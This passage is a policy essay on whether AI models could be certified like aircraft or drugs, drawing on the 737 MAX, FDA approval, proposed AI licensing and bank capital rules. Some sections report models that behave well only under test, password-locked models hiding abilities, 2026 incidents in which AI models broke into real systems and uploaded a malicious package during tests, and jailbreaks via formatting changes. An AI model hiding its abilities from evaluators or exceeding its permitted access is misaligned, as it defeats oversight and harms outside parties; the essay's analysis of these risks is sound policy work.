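No manufacturer can demonstrate so low a rate by flying the aircraft and waiting for something to go wrong. Suppose a failure happens at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−λn). If testers have seen none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

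e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 hours. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. A thousand aircraft would need 342 years, and the testing would have to start again if the manufacturer changed the design. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn by testing an AI model.

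### How certifiers manage without three billion hours of tests

For physical parts, engineers rely on calculation. They know how metal weakens under repeated loads, and they can test hundreds of copies of a valve or sensor until they wear out. They then use redundancy to reach much lower failure rates than they could measure. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if the failures are independent. The FAA also wants designers to assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it seems, and to ensure the aircraft would survive.

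Such calculations can be badly wrong. Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two did so within ten days in January 2013, when the entire fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. Boeing had considered the danger because of the special condition, but underestimated how easily one overheating cell could set off others.

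Redundancy is much less helpful for software, because programs fail from human mistakes rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered two ways to establish that software meets the extremely low failure rates aircraft need. Engineers could extrapolate from how quickly they had been finding bugs, or separate teams could write several versions of a program that vote on the output. They concluded that neither method could work, because confirming its assumptions would take the same impossible amount of testing it was supposed to replace.

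John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already cast doubt on voting among separately written programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave 27 programmers the same specification and ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs failed very rarely, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini added a rule of thumb. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

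The aviation industry controls how engineers write software instead of measuring how often it fails. The current standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and the FAA accepts it as a way of complying with its rules. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and for many Level A objectives someone other than the author must do the checking.

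The testing also becomes more thorough with each level. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. One test that sets off the alarm runs every line of the code. Level A requires tests showing that each condition by itself affects whether the alarm sounds, so engineers must also check that the alarm stays silent when the aircraft is low with its wheels down, and when it is high with its wheels up.

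Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite aviation as proof that regulators can set and verify numerical safety limits for highly complex systems. This fairly describes how certifiers treat pumps and sensors, but DO-178C, the aviation software standard, gives no failure rate for a program. Levy and Perl also report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under the standard failed. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a failure, because the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes followed a dangerous specification correctly.

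### New software on a 1967 design

The FAA had a strong safety record before the MAX. The Special Committee reported that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. This comparison somewhat overstates the FAA's achievement, because two crashes had killed 340 people in 1996, and the committee credited training, procedures and technology as well as oversight. The 2019 figure also excludes the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes that financial year, because both were on foreign airlines.

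Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

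MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

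Boeing had to classify how dangerous it would be if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how it did so. For normal flight, Boeing chose "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would see the stabiliser moving by itself, recognise a fault that they had trained for, and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement. When a sensor really fails, the crew must work out what is wrong while the control column may also be shaking to warn of a stall and the two pilots' instruments may be showing different speeds and altitudes.

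Boeing had evidence that pilots might react too slowly to MCAS. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The classification determined how much protection MCAS needed. The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single good sensor can meet that limit. If Boeing had classified the danger as catastrophic, it would have had to show that no single failure could cause it, so MCAS could not have depended on one sensor.

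In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing left the classification unchanged. The House committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

### What the FAA did not know

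In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they called it a new function. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders for the MAX, so the promise could have cost Boeing $200 million.

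Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS in 2016, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee also found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the ten-second test, though no rule required it to. The Special Committee noted that manufacturers did not have to disclose their design assumptions, although they usually discussed the critical ones.

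The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, also blamed both Boeing and the agency. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing failed to report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes. But Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test workers knew about the wider range of MCAS, while the official who approved the changes said nobody had mentioned it. A rule requiring Boeing to disclose more would not have ensured that the information reached the right people at the FAA.

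In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money went to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only pilot to stand trial.

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was wrong and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention this remedy. The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

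The FAA responded by ordering airlines to add instructions for handling such a fault to the flight manual. An internal FAA analysis, which Congress disclosed a year later, estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after it left Addis Ababa. This crew did cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard on their controls to stay level. The NTSB found that the flight data were consistent with the power coming back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the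 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. The safety issues in the FAA's summary of its review included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the stabiliser. Boeing's new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

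### Relying on the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA relied on Boeing for staff as well as information. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. The MAX had 93 certification plans, and the FAA initially delegated 35 of them to a special unit of Boeing staff. It delegated more as its confidence in the design grew, eventually including the flight control system.

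The members of this unit represented the FAA but were paid by Boeing, a conflict of interest similar to that of industry-funded regulators. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One member agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another member raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensors and repeated MCAS activation, but his colleagues discounted them and he did not take them to the FAA.

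Defenders of delegation reply that the FAA could never employ enough experts to do all this work itself. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 people with delegated authority, compared with about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. It also said that engineers who leave industry for a regulator gradually lose touch with new technology. Canada and Europe also use forms of delegation, and the FAA says it has relied on delegation since the 1920s. Congress also told the FAA to work towards "full utilization" of delegation, in a law that took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

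This defence of delegation is convincing for routine work, such as checking that a familiar type of seat meets a familiar standard, but less so for MCAS, which was new and could move the aircraft without a command from the pilots. But ending delegation would not have been enough to prevent the crashes. The FAA handled the flight control system itself for several years before handing it over, and its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Even after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to a staff report by the Senate Commerce Committee.

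An AI regulator would probably rely on developers even more heavily than the FAA relies on aircraft manufacturers. The FAA has inspected aircraft since 1958 and has more than 1,000 engineers, inspectors and other specialists, while a new AI agency would start with the gap in expertise that Ramakrishnan describes. Its officials would often have to ask a developer which tests to run and what the results mean.

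### Treating a change as a small one

The FAA approved the MAX by amending the 737's existing certificate, as it had for every earlier version. Under its changed-product rule, a manufacturer must meet current regulations for whatever it changes and whatever those changes affect, while unchanged parts can remain under the older rules. The FAA can also grant exceptions where meeting a current rule would add little safety or be impractical. This lets officials concentrate on what is new, provided that it is identified correctly.

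Boeing listed 12 significant changes, including the engines, the wings and a reshaped tail cone. The list did not name MCAS, which came under "system revisions". Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* that the inspector general found the FAA relies on manufacturers to say which changes are significant.

The Special Committee asked a wide range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a completely new certificate, and all of them said no. There is at least one good reason to doubt this, because a new certificate would have made it harder for Boeing to leave out a system that shows pilots what has failed and which warning to deal with first. Newly certified airliners have commonly had such a system since 1982, but the FAA excused the MAX from the requirement after Boeing argued that adding the system would be impractical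 and expensive. The crews in both crashes then faced a confusing set of simultaneous warnings.

The committee also noted that the older 737's flight control system had operated safely for 200 million hours. By the rule of three, even 200 million hours without a catastrophic failure would only show that the rate was below about one per 67 million hours, a limit still 15 times the target. Those hours also provided no evidence about MCAS, which the older aircraft did not have. The committee recommended that the FAA look more closely at how several changes might combine, and at whether assumptions about an old design still hold for a new version.

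Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and the House committee drew a harsher conclusion from this. It argued that if two aircraft that complied with the rules could crash within five months, the rules themselves were at fault. Neither account is entirely neutral, because the House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report and the Special Committee had described its own work as "collaborative, not investigatory". But the House committee had obtained Boeing's internal records, which makes its account of what the company withheld more reliable.

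An AI regulator would face this problem much more often. Boeing went about 20 years between the last two generations of the 737, while AI developers release new models several times a year and adjust them in between. One version can also differ greatly from the last in a dangerous skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in hacking. If officials examined only the changes that a developer listed, they could miss a hazard like MCAS. If they examined everything again and took as long as the FAA does, the model would be obsolete before they finished.

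### The 2020 act and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf inside a manufacturer. It must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on a new critical feature.

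The FAA has carried out several of the reforms. Since 2022 it has required manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with delegated staff, who may speak to FAA officials directly at any time. In 2024 it ordered manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. It already required airlines to have them.

Congress weakened another reform in the act, which barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern warning system after December 2022. The FAA had not certified two further versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

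The act also required an expert panel on safety at Boeing, which made 53 recommendations in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and lay-off decisions. A month earlier, the cover over an unused exit had blown off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. Type certification could not have caught this fault, because the design was sound but the factory had not followed it.

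In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations about the FAA's certification process and its oversight of Boeing. Two remained open in June 2026, according to the inspector general's office, including one to update the changed-product rule.

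## Proposals to certify AI models like aircraft

Several people called for AI licences before anyone had worked out how a regulator would issue them. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, both told the US Senate that they favoured licensing the most capable models. *Certified Safe* (2024) then set out a full procedure, modelled mainly on the FAA's type certification. Under this procedure, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have authority over every model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. As far as outsiders could tell, no developer had yet used that much computation to train a model.

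| Phase | What the developer provides | What the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it intends to use | Entry into the process, if the model is above the threshold |
| Before training | The design, timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and data-centre security | The start of training |
| Training | Test results from partly trained versions | The requirements for this model and the plan for testing them |
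| Showing compliance | Results of the agreed tests, with arguments that they meet each requirement | Release, under stated conditions |
| After release | Incident reports and repeated tests | Continued use, which it can suspend or end |

The developer would need approval before training because a finished model could be stolen. Anyone who copied its weights would have the complete model, even if the regulator never allowed its release. The developer would also have to predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. If it did far better than predicted, for instance by matching the best existing models a third of the way through, officials could halt training.

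After training, the developer would run the agreed tests, using methods meant to bring out the model's worst behaviour. Officials would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model passed, the developer would receive a "model deployment card" listing the conditions of release, and any use outside those conditions would be illegal.

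*Certified Safe* rates twelve difficulties facing its own scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme cannot succeed without much more work. Two of these, writing a complete list of safety requirements and proving that a model meets each one, are the central tasks of certification. The FAA's list contains exact rules, such as one requiring emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The scheme copies the FAA's procedure in detail but leaves the future regulator to write the equivalent rules for AI.

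### Why approval works for drugs

The other common model for AI approval is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the FDA as having both the power to make a company test a product and the power to forbid the next step if the results are poor. Companies therefore test more than they otherwise would. They also have reason to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the FDA has yet to approve.

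These powers depend on conditions that took decades to develop. An approved molecule does not change. Doctors, hospitals and insurers help test or supply it, so a company would struggle to hide a trial or sell an unapproved drug. Specialists know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs because many patients take the same drug.

Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages. Other companies can retrain a model or build new software around it, so it is unclear when the result is a new product that needs its own approval. Nobody has a complete list of the harms to test for or knows how likely each one is. Carpenter and Ezell also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. Even the FDA finds it hard to enforce testing once a drug is on sale. Five years after the agency approved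 a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Congress didn't require evidence of safety before sale until 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze had killed more than 100 people. It added a requirement for proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators might likewise start with reporting and incident records, then require approval once they know what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the danger that the first disaster could be too severe to learn from.

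### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Amodei favoured a gradual approach until 2026. He wrote two public letters about California's SB 1047 in 2024 but had mixed feelings about the bill, because he feared that a law written too early would miss the real risks. Amodei says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules. He writes that when a developer gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work, while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. He therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. He changed his mind after concluding from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that AI already posed a serious threat to computer security.

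Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework with his essay. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The test is therefore partly model-based and partly entity-based. A university that trained a very large model and a rich company that trained only small ones would both be exempt.

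Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and, whenever they released a significantly more capable model, a "system card" describing the tests and results. They would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

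Each developer would have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common fund could pay them. Paying evaluators from a common fund would avoid one weakness of the FAA's system, in which Boeing paid the staff who made findings on the FAA's behalf.

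Despite Amodei's comparison with the FAA, the framework is closer to the American system for cars than to aircraft certification. It does not require a developer to get approval before each release. It offers lawmakers several ways to give an agency power to "block or deter" dangerous models. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

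One option would also forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would provide the protection against political favouritism that Amodei wants. But if a developer and its evaluator both made a mistake like Boeing's about MCAS, officials who noticed it could not act unless they also found a fault in the reports or the evaluation.

The proposal therefore relies heavily on evaluators, but Anthropic admits that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet. OpenAI's own plan, published eight days earlier, had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for explaining how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk or who would do it.

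### What 10,000 successful tests can prove

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 test prompts and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, the model could still fail about 300,000 times a day. To show that it fails no more than once a day, the evaluator would need about three billion prompts without a failure.

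The calculation is different for rare and dangerous requests. Suppose one request in a million is for help with a weapon, or 1,000 a day. A random sample of 10,000 requests would almost certainly contain none, so evaluators have to write dangerous prompts themselves. If the model refused every one of 10,000 such prompts, the rule of three would still allow 0.3 failures a day, or about two a week.

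Both results hold only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky's team in which minor formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. An evaluator who used a single format could record 10,000 refusals while people who formatted the same requests differently got answers.

Aircraft certifiers get around the same arithmetic with engineering calculations and redundancy, but neither works well for AI models.

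### Operating limits and later additions

An aircraft with a type certificate has a flight manual that sets a maximum speed, weight and altitude, and pilots are trained to stay within these limits. The nearest equivalent in *Certified Safe* is the deployment card, which might allow a developer to offer a model on a public website, or only to its own employees. The card restricts who can use the model, but not what they ask it to do. A ban on certain tasks would be more like a speed limit, but useful and dangerous tasks often need the same skills, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

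A model's abilities can also grow after release, even if its weights stay the same. Programmers can write software around a model, known as scaffolding, that lets it use other programs or try a task many times and keep the best result. Researchers also discovered that simply telling models to reason step by step could greatly improve their results, and this worked for every sufficiently capable model, including those already on sale.

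An airline needs the FAA's approval to make a major modification to an aircraft, so officials learn about the change before anyone flies with it. Connecting an AI model to a new tool usually requires no permission. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers and officials periodically repeat their tests using the most advanced techniques available. This would cover widely known methods, but not ones that criminals kept secret. It would also be difficult to make the businesses that add the tools responsible for testing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these businesses often have less expertise than the original developer and no access to its confidential information.

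### Models that mistake tests for real use, and the reverse

Certification relies on a product behaving in service as it did in the test. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could encourage advanced models to behave well only during tests. A dishonest developer could also arrange this, as Volkswagen did for diesel emissions tests. Researchers have built "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model until someone enters the password, so officials might approve a model without seeing its full abilities.

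In 2026 several AI models mistook the real world for a test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI Model from Meta Also Hacked Another Company During Testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

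An aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype because a test flight can kill people on the ground. The 2026 incidents are a good argument for a similar rule on dangerous AI tests. *Certified Safe* comes close to proposing such a rule. Its regulator would approve safety measures before training and expect developers to run risky experiments in protected environments.

Anthropic's framework might not have required prompt reports of such incidents. Its 15-day reporting deadline applies to theft or malicious alteration of model weights, death or injury from loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a company during a test, conceals nothing and does little damage probably fits none of these categories.

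### Releases every few weeks

The FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft type. In 2024, *Certified Safe* assumed that developers would release a new generation of models every one or two years. It proposed saving time by having officials write the requirements while the model was still training. Releases have since become much more frequent. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google Continues to Accelerate Its Release Cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, a developer would release about 150 models in five years.

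Many versions of a model would differ only slightly from one another, and a regulator could ignore the small changes. Anthropic's proposal would require a new system card only if a model was "materially" more capable in one of the four risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards. But the developer would make that judgment first, just as Boeing decided which changes to the 737 were significant. *Certified Safe* is stricter, requiring the developer to repeat a large sample of the tests if it retrains a model during the review. This would catch more unexpected effects, but it would discourage developers from correcting a fault they discovered late.

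### Safety cases

Some supporters of certification think officials should judge safety cases as well as failure rates. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have used safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. *Certified Safe* proposes accepting them where no single test could show that a model met a requirement.

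The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. This could depend on two narrower claims, that the model's safeguards block dangerous requests and that nobody can steal the weights and remove those safeguards. Biologists could test the first claim by trying to get past the safeguards, and security specialists could test the second by trying to break into the data centre. A reviewer can then see what the conclusion depends on and what may be missing, such as the possibility that an employee leaks the weights deliberately, if "steal" does not include that.

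Some researchers would also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If a case needs ten claims to be true and the reviewer is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. Most regulators would find that unacceptable when the risk is a biological weapon.

Boeing's assessment of MCAS was also a reasoned argument, and it failed because it depended on a false assumption about how pilots would react. A safety case makes such assumptions easier to find if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to question them, so it would help an expert regulator more than a new one.

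### Statistical certificates for narrow uses

Levy and Perl defend numerical certification. Their method works best for systems with a single, well-defined job. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the system must stay within that limit. A statistical test then estimates whether the system meets this requirement. Their example is the vision system for a car's automatic brakes, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor.

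For each image, the tester creates many slightly altered copies and records how confident the system is in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The tester repeats this for many images and averages the results. On networks small enough for researchers to calculate the exact rate, the estimates were within 1% of it.

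That is impressive, but Levy and Perl's target for the brakes is one failure in a billion hours. They limit the error in the average with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. It gives the number of images needed, *n*, for a permitted error *t* and a chance α of exceeding it:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For an error of one in a billion with 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion images. A computer that checked a million images a second would take roughly 73,000 years, and the result would still need converting from failures per image to failures per hour. An error of one in 1,000 would need only 2.3 million images, so the method could be useful for less demanding targets.

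The method is harder to apply to language models. When researchers introduced typing errors into sentences, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, which the method needs to give a formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest testing a related kind of change for which the curve does fit, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. But a certificate for synonyms provides little evidence of how a model handles typing errors. The method also covers only accidental failures, so it could not certify a model against use by hackers or terrorists.

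### Approval for a few severe risks

Anthropic's proposal covers only four risks, so it does not need a general measure of safety. Evaluators can more easily test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen than whether it is "safe". The limit would also make it harder for an official to block a model because of the political slant of its answers.

A narrow question can also reduce the testing needed. If specialists remove a model's safeguards and still cannot get it to perform a dangerous task, evaluators don't have to show that it almost always refuses. But this approach fails once a model has the dangerous ability, as Amodei believes frontier models already do in hacking. The developer must then depend on safeguards, and evaluators again have to look for very rare failures in them.

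A dispute in June 2026 showed how difficult it is to decide when a safeguard is good enough. The US government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block models, but the two disagreed about what should justify using it. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026), Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's severity and argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company and the government then began discussing a common method for evaluating jailbreaks, while the models stayed offline.

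The four risks exclude most of the harms in the chatbot lawsuits. Anthropic would leave those harms to other laws and says that compliance with its framework should not protect a developer from lawsuits. That would prevent a repeat of *Geier*, in which the airbag standard protected Honda.

Amodei also sees the proposal as temporary and thinks governments may need more aggressive measures once the aircraft comparison no longer fits. He gives biological weapons as an example, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than one caused by hacking.

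### Whether certification would protect large developers

Critics say that certification would protect established developers from competition. Much of the cost is the same for every company, so it burdens small ones more. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.2% for one earning $10 billion. Established developers also benefit from experience with officials. *Certified Safe* cites research on product approval suggesting that companies with many products tend to get faster decisions and need to provide less evidence.

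Anthropic responds that its thresholds exempt small companies. "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold," Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED. The magazine countered that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars to develop, so a handful of promising startups could qualify. These are also the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic, and a startup could reach the $1 billion spending threshold before earning anything. *Certified Safe* calls this difficulty "shallow" because it proposes to help newcomers with subsidies and extra attention from officials. Subsidies could cover the tests but could not make up for months of delay when rivals release models every few weeks.

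Exempting small companies also becomes riskier as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with the abilities implied by its threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A small company could then build a dangerous model without coming near Anthropic's financial thresholds. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on what models can do. Applying that threshold to companies of any size would close the gap, but it would also subject small companies to rules designed for some of the richest companies in the world.

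## Bank regulation after 2008

Unlike car and aircraft regulators, who judge products, bank regulators judge whole companies, because a bank's safety depends on everything it owns and owes. Prudential regulation, meaning rules to keep financial firms sound, existed long before the financial crisis of 2008, but governments responded to the crisis by making it far stricter for the largest banks.

### Lessons from the crisis

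At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its owners' money and $383.6 billion of debts, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission Congress set up. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out the owners' stake. Bear Stearns was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, so its lenders could stop funding it any morning. In March 2008 many of them did, and JPMorgan Chase bought the firm with help from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

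Ordinary banks also had little capital. The rules required them to hold very little against mortgage securities with top grades from credit-rating agencies, and many of those securities later lost much of their value.

Losses at one firm then spread to others. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, a money-market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, including ones with no Lehman debt, until the US Treasury guaranteed them. The Treasury also invested about $245 billion in banks and later recovered it with a profit. Britain paid £45.5 billion for shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland and had lost about £10 billion by the time it sold the last of them in 2025.

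Shareholders and executives had taken the profits in good years, while taxpayers and people who lost their jobs in the recession bore much of the risk. Rules on individual products could not have dealt with this. An official who examined Bear Stearns's securities one at a time would not have learned that the firm could run out of money overnight.

### A worked balance sheet

In 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators from the main economies, agreed on a set of standards called Basel III. Each country then writes its own rules to apply them. The central requirement compares a bank's common equity, the money that belongs to its ordinary shareholders, with its risk-weighted assets. Safer assets get a lower weight, as in this simplified bank:

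| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Business loans | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 800 | | 600 |

Basel III sets a minimum of 4.5% and adds a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. So the bank needs 42 of common equity (7% of 600) and can borrow the other 758 from depositors and lenders. The previous Basel agreement required only 2%, or 12. This example leaves out the wider requirements in both agreements, which banks can meet partly with other kinds of capital.

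Capital is funding that the bank never has to repay, so losses fall on the shareholders first. It is not cash that the bank has locked away. If borrowers default and the bank loses 25, its equity falls to 17, or about 2.8% of its risk-weighted assets if those stay at 600. The table shows what happens under American rules after this and other losses.

| Loss | Equity left | Ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
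| 5 | 37 | 6.2% | The bank can spend no more than 40% of recent profits on dividends, share buybacks and executive bonuses |
| 15 | 27 | 4.5% | It must stop those payments |
| 25 | 17 | 2.8% | It must submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators can limit its growth, replace its managers or make it sell shares or merge |
| 42 | 0 | 0% | It is insolvent |

Regulators can take control of a bank before it becomes insolvent. If the bank with 17 of equity left lost another 2, its equity would fall below 2% of its total assets, and regulators would normally have to take control of it within 90 days.

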